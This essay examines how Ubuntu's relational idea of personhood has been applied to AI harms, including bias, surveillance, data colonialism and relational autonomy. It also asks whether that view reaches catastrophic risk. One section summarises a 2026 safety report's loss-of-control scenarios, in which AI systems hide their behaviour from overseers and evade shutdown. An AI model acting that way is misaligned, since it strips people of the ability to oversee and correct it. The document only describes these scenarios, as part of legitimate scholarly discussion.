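# Ubuntu Accounts of AI Harm and Whether They Extend to Catastrophic Risk

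## Ubuntu, personhood and the kinds of AI risk

Ubuntu is a family of ethical ideas from southern Africa which hold that a human being becomes a person through relationships with other people. The word comes from the Nguni languages, which include isiZulu and isiXhosa; the equivalent is *botho* in Sotho-Tswana languages and *hunhu* in Shona. A proverb usually sums up these ideas; in isiZulu it is *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". Since about 2020, a number of African scholars have applied these ideas to artificial intelligence. They argue that AI systems do harm by damaging the relationships people live in, and that an ethics that starts from the rational individual overlooks this damage.

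Most Ubuntu scholarship on AI harm concerns systems already in use. In a largely separate literature, researchers ask whether AI might escape human control or even end humanity. Whether Ubuntu can contribute to that literature depends a good deal on what its thinkers mean by a person and whom they count as a member of the community.

### Two senses of "person"

The proverb uses "person" in two senses. The first occurrence means a member of the human species, whatever they have done. The second means someone who has grown into the generosity, respect and reliability that human beings ought to show, which happens through how they treat other people, usually over years. If both occurrences had the same sense, the proverb would seem either trivially true, because everyone learns to talk from somebody, or false, because a hermit is still a human being.

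Kenneth Kaunda, the first president of Zambia, praised Margaret Thatcher as "truly a person", by which he meant more than that she was human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person* uses the remark, which the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu had cited, to introduce the idea that personhood comes in degrees. Mokgoro (1998), a judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court writing on ubuntu and the law, draws on the poet Mazisi Kunene for a similar idea. On this view, ubuntu is a *potential* for being human that can rise and fall within one lifetime, and people realise it through close and sympathetic relations with their group.

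This view is generally called relational personhood. It holds that people achieve and keep moral personhood through their relationships and their conduct towards others, but "through" can be read in a weaker or a stronger sense. On the weaker reading, other people help cause someone's personhood, since no one develops a conscience alone. On the stronger reading, relationships are part of what being a person consists in, so whoever destroys them destroys some of the person. The legal scholar Kamga translates the Sesotho and isiZulu versions literally as "a person is a person *only* through others", and his "only" suggests the stronger reading. Two West African philosophers had the classic argument about how strong the reading should be.

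### Can someone fail at being a person?

In a 1984 essay, the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued that in African thought the community defines the person, whereas Western philosophers had looked for a fixed inner quality such as rationality, will or memory. Being born to human parents is not enough, because a child acquires personhood gradually by taking on obligations and carrying them out. Gyekye (2002), in *Person and community in African thought*, quotes him as saying that "personhood is something at which individuals could fail". As *Ancestral Existence and the Mind's Afterlife* interprets him, Menkiti holds that only human beings have the capacity to become persons, and that they need the right social upbringing to do so.

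Flikschuh (2016), in *The arc of personhood*, describes the course of such a life. An infant is a human being whose needs the community must meet, but it is not yet a person, and Menkiti calls it "it". Responsibilities and entitlements accumulate through adolescence and middle age into the wisdom of old age. The process can continue after death, because the dead may become ancestors, who still take part in the community without a body. Personhood ends only when the ancestor passes into the nameless dead and becomes an "it" again.

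Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian, thought all this overstated, and in an essay first published in 1992 he examines Menkiti's evidence. Menkiti had noticed that English speakers call a baby "it". Gyekye answers that a fact about English is odd evidence for African thought, and that Akan, a major language of Ghana, uses the same pronoun for infants, old men and dogs. Menkiti had also pointed out that funerals are elaborate for the old and plain for small children. Gyekye replies that many old people also get plain funerals, when the community thinks little of what they did with their lives. He adds that Akan parents hold back their grief for a child for reasons unrelated to its personhood, such as a belief that mourning too hard will leave the mother infertile.

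Gyekye proposes "moderate" communitarianism instead. He holds that people are by nature communal, but also rational, capable of virtue, and able to judge and choose. He writes, "It is not the community that creates these attributes; it discovers and nurtures them." Relationships therefore only partly make up a person, and people can step back from their community's customs, criticise them and sometimes reject them. People also have a dignity that does not depend on membership in the community. Gyekye argues for this dignity in two ways, one based on an Akan maxim that all people are children of God and the other on Kant and the human capacity for moral autonomy. On either argument, rights follow from dignity.

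Menkiti and Gyekye disagree about whether someone whom Akan speakers would call a "useless person" lacks personhood. Suppose a man of fifty has never married or raised children, has made nothing of his trade, and stays at home when the neighbours need help with the harvest. Menkiti thinks that people attain personhood "in direct proportion as one participates in communal life", so on his account this man has failed at being a person, or has become one only to a small degree. Gyekye thinks the man has failed to achieve social status and has lost his neighbours' respect, but is still fully a person. The Akan have a harsher verdict for the cruel and selfish, "he is not a person". Gyekye reads even that as moral criticism, which presupposes that its target, unlike an animal, could have behaved better.

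Menkiti and Gyekye disagree partly about how to use the word "person". Both recognise a status that every human being has and a further one that people achieve. Menkiti reserves "person" for those who achieve the second, while Gyekye applies it to everyone. They also differ in substance over what protects the useless man if his community decides it would do better without him. Gyekye can appeal to the man's dignity, but it is less clear what Menkiti can appeal to.

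Flikschuh defends Menkiti here. She argues that the fear of a community that withholds personhood begs the question, since one might just as well stress the community's responsibility. If its task is to make persons out of infants, then a community that often fails at the task has failed itself. She also observes that "I am because we are", the formula Menkiti borrows from the Kenyan theologian John Mbiti, is in the first person, so I recognise my own membership and nobody can do that for me. This seems a fair reading of Menkiti, but it works better for the infant than for the fifty-year-old. He may be willing to say "I am because we are", but Menkiti also ties personhood to discharging the obligations that go with one's "stations", and other people decide what the stations are. The Akan norms that Gyekye lists include marriage and bringing up children, which not everyone can or wants to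 do. Manzini (2018), in *Menkiti's normative communitarian conception of personhood as gendered, ableist and anti-queer*, concludes that the account marginalises people on at least one of the grounds in her title, and that philosophers should reject it.

Moderate communitarianism also has a weakness. It secures the useless man's worth, but his claims against his neighbours are less secure, because Gyekye ranks duties above rights and allows a community to override some individual rights occasionally to protect its own good.

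Menkiti and Gyekye can both accept the notion of *standing in community*, which is useful for thinking about harm. People have this standing when others recognise them as able to give and receive, to answer for themselves and to take part in common decisions. Both philosophers can call it a serious wrong to destroy someone's standing, but they would describe the injury differently. On Menkiti's account the victim loses some personhood, while on Gyekye's the victim keeps all of it but loses the conditions for living it out. Menkiti's account makes the injury deeper but leaves the victim with less to appeal to when objecting to it.

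### Who belongs to the community

Every reading includes living human beings, and most also include the ancestors. As Flikschuh explains, Menkiti claims that ancestors literally exist in space and time, independently of anyone's mind, though without bodies. Not everyone who dies becomes an ancestor. It may depend on how the person lived and on whether the community performs the burial rites. Some African thinkers who accept that ancestors exist do not class them as persons.

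The unborn are a harder case, and the textual support is thinner. The encyclopedia entry *Communitarianism in African Thought* says Menkiti describes a commonwealth of past, present and future lives, and popular statements of Ubuntu often name the living, the dead and the unborn together. But unlike an ancestor, a child who will be born in 2150 has no name, descendants or record of conduct, and on Menkiti's account even a newborn is not yet a person. At most, it seems to follow that future people are members of the commonwealth to whom the living owe something, but not yet persons.

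Gyekye denies that every duty corresponds to a right. Someone who helps a stranger in distress need not first establish that the stranger has a right to help, because the stranger's situation is reason enough to respond. If this is correct, the fact that people who don't exist yet hold no rights now does not rule out duties towards them, although Gyekye does not himself apply the argument to future generations.

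Ancestors also depend on the future. Flikschuh highlights Menkiti's strange remark that it makes sense to say "I am looking forward to my own past". A living woman can look forward to being an ancestor, but presumably she can become one only if a community survives to bury her and to go on living with her afterwards.

Some philosophers extend Ubuntu well beyond humans. Imafidon, in *African philosophy's challenge to Western reductionism*, includes deities, animals, trees and bodies of water, and offers "a being is a being through other beings" as a second translation of the Ubuntu maxim. Others want less metaphysics. Thaddeus Metz, for example, has recast the tradition as a secular moral principle about honouring certain relationships.

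### A public word, and one tradition among many

Ubuntu entered South African law and politics as apartheid ended. The interim Constitution of 1993 closed with a passage on national unity that included the phrase "a need for ubuntu but not for victimisation", and the 1995 statute that set up the Truth and Reconciliation Commission repeated it. The Commission, chaired by Archbishop Desmond Tutu, heard victims of apartheid-era abuses and could grant amnesty to perpetrators of political crimes who told the full truth about them. Tutu defended this arrangement by appealing to ubuntu. He argued that torturers had damaged their own humanity as well as their victims', and that the country needed to restore both. Several victims' families, including Steve Biko's, went to court because amnesty took away their claim to justice. Their case is a real example of the trade-off that moderate communitarianism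 permits, in which an individual right gives way to a communal good.

The Constitutional Court took up ubuntu in *S v Makwanyane*, the 1995 judgment that abolished the death penalty. Most of the judges relied mainly on rights such as dignity, and several also invoked ubuntu. They used it alongside individual rights rather than in place of them, which is closer to Gyekye's view than to Menkiti's. *Ubuntu in a post-apartheid South African context* cites *PE Municipality v Various Occupiers*, a later judgment on the eviction of people living unlawfully on others' land, as another in which the Court interpreted the concept. Cornell and Van Marle (2005) examine Mokgoro's opinion in the *Khosa* case, which concerned non-citizens' access to social grants, and ask how ubuntu could have served as a principle there.

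None of this makes Ubuntu "the African view". Menkiti and Gyekye came from Nigeria and Ghana, thousands of kilometres from where the Nguni languages are spoken, and Flikschuh warns readers against taking even Menkiti's position for that of Africans in general. Horsthemke, in *African communalism, persons, and the case of non-human animals*, treats the idea that a person is a person through other persons as closely related to African communalism but not identical to it. The dispute over the baby pronoun shows why such caution is useful, since Menkiti's generalisation fails for two language groups in Ghana alone. Writers on Ubuntu can borrow the two men's theories, but those theories are not evidence of what Zulu or Sotho speakers believe.

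### Kinds of AI risk

*Present harm* is harm that deployed AI systems already cause. A bank's scoring system may reject applicants because of where they live. A camera network may track the residents of a neighbourhood. Low-paid workers may spend their days labelling violent material to train a model to filter it.

*Power asymmetry* is a lasting inequality between those who build and own AI and those who are subject to it. It is more a condition than an event, and it can exist before anyone gets hurt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives some idea of its size. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, which shuts out most of the world's institutions. The report also cites an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to economic growth in advanced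 economies as in low-income countries.

*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of harm on the scale of whole societies or of humanity. *Existential risk* is the kind of catastrophic risk where the harm would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. An engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity could recover. A permanent worldwide tyranny might count as existential even if everyone survived it.

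*Loss of control* describes how a disaster comes about, whatever its size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose systems come to operate "outside of anyone's control", and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems must have capabilities such as hiding their behaviour from overseers, carrying out long plans and evading shutdown. They must also have a propensity to use these capabilities against human control, either because someone instructs them to or because training has left them with goals that nobody intended. Finally, people must have deployed them where they can do damage, for example with access to a power grid or cloud computing.

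Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that existing AI systems could not yet cause such a scenario, but it used evidence published before December 2025 and noted that the relevant capabilities were improving.

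All of that concerns *active* loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes it from a *passive* form, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important social functions that human control erodes even if no system resists it. Other writers call this kind of process gradual disempowerment.

The same document covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves the broader social effects of AI to others. Writers on Ubuntu and AI have mostly studied those broader effects. Little follows from this gap, because a theory may imply that a catastrophe is wrong even if its proponents never discussed it, provided its premises apply. Kant died in 1804 and wrote nothing about nuclear weapons, yet philosophers can sensibly ask whether his ban on using people merely as means rules out holding a city hostage to a nuclear threat. What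 Ubuntu's proponents have written about AI catastrophe is likewise a separate question from what their claims about persons and community imply about it.

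## The argument from rationality to relationality

Much of the writing on Ubuntu and AI goes back to *From Rationality to Relationality*, a 2020 discussion paper by Sabelo Mhlambi, then a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. Mhlambi argues that Western thinkers made reasoning the mark of a person and denied full personhood to people they thought reasoned badly. He argues that AI developers then built machines to the same standard, and that the machines repeat the same exclusions. He instead adopts a standard from Ubuntu, relational personhood, and concludes that the harms of AI violate it.

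Someone could accept the argument's conclusion that AI injures people through their relationships while doubting its starting claim that a Western theory of reason is to blame. The conclusion is, on the whole, easier to defend.

### Reason as the test of a person

Mhlambi criticises the rationality-centred view, which holds that individual reasoning makes someone a person and is therefore the model for machine intelligence and ethics. He argues that this view has always excluded people. It shaped an economy in which colonial powers forced markets open, a politics that imposed individualism on colonised peoples, and social hierarchies in which Enlightenment writers ranked people by race and sex. These structures in turn shape the data AI systems learn from and how people use those systems. Boston University's *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save Us from AI Bias?*, which announced a talk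 by Mhlambi, describes his research as tracing AI bias to Europe's colonial expansion.

In her doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity*, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane (2022) gives the philosophical background. Descartes rejected everything he could doubt, including the senses and the emotions, and tried to rebuild knowledge on reason alone. This left a self-contained knower who contemplates the world from a distance. Newton's physics described the world as separate particles whose future a scientist could calculate from their present positions. Birhane argues that data scientists have inherited this outlook. They separate data from the people and settings it came from, have little patience with ambiguity, and mistake the modeller's point of view for an objective one.

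In this history, Mhlambi mostly uses "rationality" to mean a test of who counts as a person, while Birhane mostly uses it to mean a detached way of knowing. An actuary might regard every customer as a full person with full rights and still believe that a spreadsheet contains all she needs to know about them. Mhlambi's abstract suggests how the two meanings could connect. If reasoning is the highest human quality, people will defer to a machine that seems to reason well. He says the machine's apparent rationality hides the fact that machine learning uncritically copies discriminatory patterns from its data.

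It is less clear that the exclusions follow from the standard of rationality. Philosophers who denied full personhood to women and Africans usually relied on a false belief that these people reasoned less well. In 1792, Mary Wollstonecraft accepted reason as the standard and argued that women met it. If she was right, the fault lay in how men applied the standard. A defender of Mhlambi could answer that whenever some people judge whether others count as persons, they will favour people like themselves. I think that answer has force, but it also applies to Ubuntu, under which some people still judge the personhood of others.

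### The three pillars

Mhlambi derives his alternative from the word *ubuntu*. According to Wright's (2020) *Research summary*, a digest of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he reads *ubu-* as a state of being and becoming, and *-ntu* as the continuing process of becoming a person. On this reading, people maintain their personhood by serving their community, and they can lose it and regain it. The test is how they treat social progress, social harmony and human dignity, which depend on one another. Others may call someone who seriously offends against any of these *akumuntu lowo*, "not a person", although the offender is still biologically human. Mhlambi would likewise judge a machine by how it serves the people around it, not by how well it reasons.

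The pillars cover harms that a list of individual rights might miss, since a system can damage social harmony without violating any one person's rights. But the pillars can also conflict. Suppose a city's cameras help the police find abducted children, which serves harmony, but also record where every resident goes, which on Mhlambi's view takes away their dignity. If the pillars depend on one another, a gain in harmony that takes away dignity may not be a real gain. That conclusion needs an argument, however, and the parents of a child who was found may not accept it.

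Mhlambi's own answer seems to be procedural. In an interview excerpted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2020), he says that developers should attend to the dignity of everyone their system affects, and that a search for fairness and consensus will always be slow. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) reads him as ranking people above material efficiency. But delay can also harm people, for example if the system is a good screening test for tuberculosis.

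It is also somewhat unclear who loses personhood when a company builds a harmful system. The judgment "not a person" applies to the wrongdoer, much as Tutu held that torturers had damaged their own humanity. But Wright also reports Mhlambi's view that surveillance and data extraction strip personhood from the people subjected to them. This view requires the stronger reading of the Ubuntu proverb, and it implies that a woman in a heavily watched township becomes less of a person through no fault of her own. On Gyekye's moderate view, she remains fully a person whatever the watchers do to her.

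### Which relationships AI damages

According to the Berkman Klein Center's notice, *From Rationality to Relationality* concludes that the harms of AI, and of automated decision-making in particular, are in essence violations of relational personhood. Wright mentions Mhlambi's five critiques of AI without listing them. Still, several harms are clear from the digest, the abstract and Mhlambi's talks, and Mhlambi's premises suggest which relationship each harm damages.

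Developers exclude marginalised communities when they design systems without involving them. *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024) cites Mhlambi on this point and describes the resulting products, which do not work for these communities, talk down to them or take no account of them. This exclusion damages the relationship between makers and users. The users have no part in the decisions, so they lack one element of standing in community.

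Organisations also damage relationships when they let a model copy old discrimination. Suppose a bank's model refuses applicants from a certain district because loan officers used to refuse people from there. The applicants lose access to credit, and the bank damages its relationship with them. Each side could once ask the other for reasons, but now the applicants have no one to argue with, since the loan officer can only report that the computer rated them a poor risk.

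*Surveillance capitalism* is a business model in which companies observe as much human behaviour as they can, to predict and then manipulate it. Mhlambi objects to the step between observing and predicting. Wright explains that to make a prediction, the company reduces a person to data points and treats that person as separate from their community, which weakens both the person and the community. Wright's example is predictive policing, in which police use software to forecast crime. In this case a public body causes the harm, along with any company that sells it the tools.

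Suppose such software gives a young man a high risk score because of his address, his past encounters with the police and the people he knows. Officers stop him more often. His friends notice and start to avoid him in case his score affects theirs. The software has helped to damage his friendships, and it did so by using his relationships as evidence against him, not by treating him as an isolated individual. Many surveillance systems map who knows whom in great detail, so the charge that they ignore relationships is not quite right. A better version of Mhlambi's complaint is that the people who run these systems exploit relationships they have no part in and do nothing to sustain.

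*Data colonialism* is the claim that taking data from people for others' profit continues the extractive pattern of colonial rule. Mhlambi compares the surplus of data with the Industrial Revolution, which sent Britain looking for new markets. Colonisers in southern Africa created a demand for technology and justified it in the name of progress, and companies now seek new data in the name of computing. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports his view that colonial economies shut Africans out of the process that created value and left them with unskilled work. In his view, companies such as Facebook, Amazon and Google now make people dependent on their products and infrastructure, while AI moves data away from marginalised communities and directs profits to the already rich.

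Suppose a foreign company gives maize farmers in Malawi a free app that identifies crop diseases from photographs. The farmers upload thousands of pictures, which the company uses to learn how the harvest is going in each district. It sells forecasts to grain traders, who then know more about the harvest than the farmers they bargain with. The company and the traders have used the farmers' own photographs to make the relationship between buyer and seller less equal.

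The comparison with colonialism holds if it concerns power more than plunder. *Decoloniality impact assessment for AI* defines *coloniality* as the persistence of colonial structures of power, knowledge and being after formal colonisation has ended, which does not require anyone to seize anything. The farmers have lost bargaining power and any say over what the company does with their pictures. But nobody forced them to install the app, and they still have their photographs, whereas colonisers who took land left its owners without it. "Colonialism" also calls to mind conquest and forced labour, and a free app with bad terms is a much smaller wrong.

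### Birhane and the limits of removing bias

Birhane's *relational ethics* is more about practice than about defining a person. She observes that algorithmic systems disproportionately harm the most vulnerable people, while most proposed remedies are technical and do not put those people at the centre. She would start with them. She treats ethics as a habit or practice that succeeds when it improves the material conditions of the people concerned, not when a system satisfies an abstract definition of "fair".

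Her reasons concern knowledge as well as justice. She draws on the American sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who distinguishes "book learning" from the wisdom people gain by living through something. Someone wrongly arrested after a faulty face match knows things about the system that its error rate doesn't measure, such as how long it took to find an officer who would listen. Lived experience is therefore a good guide to present harm, but a poorer one to harms that nobody has lived through yet.

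Birhane argues against "debiasing" because she rejects the idea that bias is a deviation from some correct description. As *Five views on the foundations of data science* explains her point, anyone who sets out to fix bias assumes that there is a single correct answer to restore. In predictive policing, arrest records partly reflect where officers have patrolled, so an engineer might reweight the data until two neighbourhoods with similar crime have similar scores. But the police would still have chosen to forecast street crime rather than, for example, wage theft. Residents would still have no say in whether the software runs, and a man with a high score would still have no way to contest it.

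Her argument is even stronger for what she calls *Cheap AI*, meaning systems whose developers claim they can read inner qualities such as honesty, emotion or criminality from a face or a walk. She thinks these qualities have no fixed physical expression. If so, a larger or better balanced dataset couldn't make the systems sound, and testing their accuracy gives them undeserved respectability. People assessed by these systems may lose their freedom, while the developers risk at most their reputations. Birhane therefore recommends a ban, but allows that strict legal safeguards might be enough for face identification, which involves less guesswork.

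Some of her examples are weaker arguments against technical fixes than others. She ran a photograph of herself through a tool that sharpens pixelated images, and it returned a woman with lighter skin, a slimmer nose, thinner lips and straight hair. A more varied set of training faces might well have solved that problem. Her audit of the Tiny Images dataset also led to its withdrawal, which was a useful intervention at the level of data. Removing bias can help, so the claim to defend is that it is often not enough and sometimes beside the point.

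*Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) endorses the same shift from rationality to relationality, but brings the focus back to the dataset. It suggests that Ubuntu can guide developers to use representative data and involve the communities a model is meant to serve. Birhane's argument implies that these communities must also have the power to refuse. Without it, they only help improve a system that someone else has already decided to build.

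Birhane names Ubuntu as one of several relational traditions, alongside Black feminist thought, embodied and enactive cognitive science, complexity science and the Russian theorist Mikhail Bakhtin. She quotes Mbiti's "I am because we are", but she treats only Black feminism and enactive cognitive science at length. The latter holds that people come to know the world by engaging with it and with each other. She introduces her own principles by asking what an ethics founded on those two traditions would look like. She also cites Mhlambi for the argument that an AI industry grounded in rationality reproduces discrimination. Her work therefore supports several of Mhlambi's conclusions, but someone who rejected Ubuntu's account of personhood could accept nearly all of her argument.

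### A theory of the person, or a business model?

A sceptic might say that theories of the person have little to do with these harms. If the Malawian farmers owned the app through a cooperative, they could keep the forecasts from the traders or sell them on their own terms. Most of the harm would disappear without anyone changing their mind about personhood. Conversely, a company whose directors believed in Ubuntu would still be under pressure to sell the forecasts if its investors wanted a return. Governments that praise social harmony have also built large surveillance systems, so surveillance does not require individualism.

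Birhane's evidence partly supports the sceptic. She and her colleagues studied highly cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences, published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and identified 67 values that the papers promoted. Performance was the most common, followed by building on past work, generalisation and efficiency. The study also traced the papers' corporate affiliations and funding. A company that sells software has commercial reasons to want performance and efficiency, whether or not its staff accept Descartes's philosophy. The philosopher Samuel Segun, in *Are Certain African Ethical Values at Risk from Artificial Intelligence?*, likewise argues that African values conflict with the basic motivation for corporate adoption of AI.

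The best reply is that a theory of the person helps make the business model look legitimate. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) argues that data colonialism depends on breaking data into individual pieces, so that each person's consent works as a contractual licence to extract. Each farmer owns a few photographs and agrees to share them, so each transaction seems fair. But the harm comes from the forecast, which exists only because thousands of farmers contributed, and no individual agreement covers it. If people thought of the data as belonging to relationships, they would ask whether the farmers had agreed *together*.

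This reply shows that individualism helps to excuse extraction, but not that it causes it. Companies may have adopted whichever theory suited them. In his abstract, Mhlambi instead treats the view of personhood as shaping markets and politics, which is a large historical claim. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) places his later work with Simona Tiribelli on relational autonomy among approaches that address political problems in AI by turning to the values of excluded cultures. If ownership is the main cause of extraction, new values alone will not do much to reduce it.

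Mhlambi's moral conclusion does not depend on the outcome of this dispute. Even if incentives explain why the company sold the forecasts, we still need some view of what the farmers were owed to explain why selling them was wrong. A view on which people live through their relationships with others is a reasonable candidate. The argument therefore explains why these practices are wrong better than it explains where they come from.

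### Machines that learn from human text

The charge that AI embodies narrow reasoning fits the early decades of the field well, when researchers wrote programs that proved theorems or applied explicit rules supplied by experts. It fits language models less obviously. Developers don't give these models a set of axioms but train them on enormous quantities of human writing, including love letters, sermons, quarrels and jokes. This writing is largely a record of people relating to one another. Descartes is also an odd intellectual ancestor for systems that learn everything from data, because he distrusted the senses and looked for knowledge that did not depend on experience.

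Mhlambi's abstract offers material for a reply, since it describes machine learning as *imitation* and refers to machines' *perceived* rationality. On this version of the charge, people think a system is reasoning impartially when it is reproducing patterns from an unequal society. This fits a language model at least as well as a theorem prover, whose rules anyone can inspect. Birhane gives the example of CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with captions. She reports that in OpenAI's own test, images of Black people had about a 14% chance of being placed in categories such as "animal", "thief" or "criminal".

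*Insidious by Design* (2026) extends the charge to the fluent text of newer models. It found that the models made no obvious errors and used no slurs, but their plausible prose reproduced racial hierarchies and gender asymmetries and left out African traditions of knowledge. The models often expressed African characters' personhood mainly through family sacrifice and communal obligation. Drawing on Mhlambi, the study interprets this as an individualist view of African life rather than an accurate picture of Ubuntu.

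That interpretation may be right, but it is hard to test. Menkiti also ties personhood to meeting one's obligations to the community, so a story about a dutiful daughter who gives up her studies for her family might be a stereotype or might fit his account of personhood. If the models had written about ambitious loners, a critic could have called that individualist too. A fairer test would be to compare the stories with ones that African writers tell about similar characters, or to ask readers from the communities concerned whether they recognise the people in them. The evidence that models reproduce hierarchies is more straightforward than the evidence that individualism explains why they do.

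Language models also still face a different relational objection. Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, describes them as simulating human social life without sharing in it. A system does not enter a relationship with anyone by learning from records of other people's relationships.

### Is "Western rationality" a fair target?

Many of the relational ideas in this debate are themselves Western. Collins is American, and most of the enactive cognitive scientists Birhane relies on work in Europe. Birhane opens her discussion of rationality by remarking that Montaigne and other Renaissance thinkers doubted whether universal principles could settle questions of law, medicine and ethics. *The Ubuntu Robot* contrasts Mbiti's formula with Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", but draws partly on Wittgenstein for its own relational view of technology.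 Western relational thought also long predates Descartes, since Aristotle called human beings political animals.

African thought also has both rational and relational elements. Gyekye's moderate communitarianism, for example, makes room for reason. People also need to reason to keep promises, settle disputes and work out what a neighbour needs. Ubuntu gives reason a place within relationships without requiring anyone to think less clearly.

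Birhane partly answers this objection by describing rationality as the *dominant* orthodoxy, not the only Western view. Computer science students all learn to optimise an objective, but they can graduate without hearing of Collins or Bakhtin. Western relational theories may also keep some of the assumptions she objects to. Philosophers who ask how to divide responsibility among the many people behind an algorithm often treat them all as moral equals inside the same institutions, which does not describe the positions of a content moderator in Nairobi and a vice-president in California. The criticism is therefore fair if aimed at habits in computing, but "Western" is a poor name for those habits.

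*Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) more modestly suggests that Ubuntu could supplement the utilitarian, individualistic and duty-based approaches common in AI ethics, with human dignity understood as the capacity to relate to others communally. This keeps most of what Mhlambi needs to criticise the loan model or the crop app, without replacing one civilisation's idea of a person with another's.

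If relational views are so widespread, though, Ubuntu's contribution becomes harder to identify. Dorothea Gädeke asks what "relationality" means if African, feminist, Chinese and perhaps Marxist and Christian thought all share it, and compares Ubuntu with neo-republicanism. Neo-republicans hold that people are unfree when they live under someone else's unchecked power, even if that person treats them kindly. This relational theory has Western roots, and it easily accounts for the case of the Malawian farmers, who are under the power of a company they cannot control.

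Changing the example shows where the two theories differ. Suppose a new law gives the farmers control over the company and a fair share of its profits. The app works well, and after a few seasons the farmers stop visiting each other's fields to look at a sick plant and talk about the rain. Nobody dominates anybody, so a neo-republican has no grounds to object. An Ubuntu thinker can still say that the farmers have lost something, because those visits were part of being neighbours.

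## How AI is said to weaken autonomy, consent and human company

Nobody tricked the farmers who stopped visiting each other's fields into using the app, and nobody hid its terms. An inspector who asked only whether each farmer had chosen freely would find nothing wrong. AI ethics codes usually address that question under the heading of autonomy. Several scholars who draw on Ubuntu think it is too narrow, and they make related complaints about consent to data collection and about machines that stand in for human company.

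### Autonomy and the lone chooser

Mhlambi, who had traced the harms of AI to a rationalist idea of the person, later wrote about autonomy with Simona Tiribelli, a moral philosopher at the University of Macerata in Italy. In *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (2023), they argue that people who write AI principles have adopted one mainly liberal notion of autonomy, rational self-determination. Principles built on this notion miss many of the ways people lose autonomy, as well as a wider range of harms that go back to colonisation and fall mostly on people who were already marginalised.

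Tiribelli expands on this in *Inequalities and artificial intelligence*, a sole-authored article from the same year. In the codes she discusses, autonomy usually means something like human control over the system, freedom to withdraw consent, or freedom from manipulation and surveillance. All of these protect someone who already has options and a settled view of them. She also separates autonomy from fairness. Fairness principles treat people as recipients and concern whether a system distributes opportunities evenly, while autonomy principles treat people as agents. Some people may get their fair share of opportunities and still lack the power to act on them.

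Suppose a young woman in a South African township opens a job-matching app. Apartheid governments kept most Black women out of skilled work, and her mother and aunts cleaned houses. The app's model has learned that women from her district take cleaning jobs, so it lists those first. She clicks on them, and the app records the clicks as her preference. It gives her no false information, and she can delete her account at any time.

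She has kept her autonomy by the usual standard. But Tiribelli reports that relational scholars broadly agree that oppression has often already shaped both people's options and their judgments about them, so a choice that looks autonomous may only rationalise the oppression. The app has also changed who advises her. She might once have asked a teacher, who could have told her that she was good with figures and should try bookkeeping. The app bases its advice only on what women like her have done before, so she loses a chance to form a different ambition.

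*Relational autonomy* is self-direction understood as a capacity that social relationships create and can destroy. Tiribelli names some conditions it depends on, such as social support and recognition in communitarian thought, and solidarity in Ubuntu. On this view, developers who respect autonomy have to avoid interfering with users and also ask whether their system leaves people with the support and recognition they need to act.

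Tiribelli, like Birhane, therefore thinks that evening out a system's results across groups is not a sufficient remedy. The job app could show the township's women and men the same list and still leave the township as cut off from skilled work as before. She wants developers to use the system's ability to find patterns to discover where a disparity comes from and who keeps it going. They might find that firms in the next suburb never interview anyone from the young woman's district. They could then raise this with the firms and introduce the young woman to a neighbour who had trained as a bookkeeper.

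It is hard to say when a developer would have done enough. A company can check whether users can withdraw consent, but investigating the sources of oppression in a district could take a team of researchers years. A workable rule would have to define the extent of a developer's duty, perhaps based on how much the system affects people's prospects.

The criticism also applies better to AI codes than to liberal philosophy as a whole. Joseph Raz, a liberal, held that people are autonomous only if they have an adequate range of options, so he could also object to the job app. Tiribelli, like Birhane, criticizes only the mainstream Western view.

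Colonial history plays a smaller part in the argument than the title *Decolonizing AI Ethics* might suggest. It explains why the harm falls where it does and may help to show who owes a remedy, but the harm to the young woman is clear without it. A similar app could narrow the ambitions of a young man in a former mining town in Wales. Some harms with a colonial history can also be condemned without a relational principle. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* describes the use of biometric identification, facial recognition and location tracking to restrict people's movement, often along racial lines, which any liberal can condemn. The relational principle is most useful where nobody blocks a person's choice and the problem is how that person came to have only those options.

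Tiribelli (2026), in *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance*, moves from autonomy to personhood and what it means for someone's identity to flourish. She examines Ubuntu alongside the ethics of the Mapuche, an Indigenous people of Chile and Argentina, and the Māori of New Zealand. She argues that the main relational values of all three are largely missing from mainstream AI ethics, and that the way AI is now designed and used significantly undermines them. To bring the traditions together, she proposes "Two-Eyed Seeing", an Indigenous approach in which people look at a problem through both Indigenous and Western knowledge.

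The wider comparison helps answer the suspicion that only someone who already accepts Ubuntu can see relational harm. But considering both individual and collective views does not by itself settle what to do when they disagree. Many Māori, for example, regard genealogy as belonging to the whole kin group. Suppose a woman wants to upload her family tree to a commercial ancestry site. On an individual view, she may do so because it is her family, but on a collective view she needs her relatives' agreement because it is their family too.

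### Consent to data about other people

Data about one person often contains data about others. A contact list holds other people's numbers, a DNA test reveals facts about blood relatives, and every payment has two parties. If friends tend to resemble each other in income or health, a company that knows enough about a woman's friends can also make a reasonable guess about her, even if she has told it nothing.

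Shared records are a problem for the model of individual consent that the University of Cape Town essay criticises. The model assumes that informed individuals can freely choose how others use their data, but when two people share a record, one can disclose information that the other wanted to keep private.

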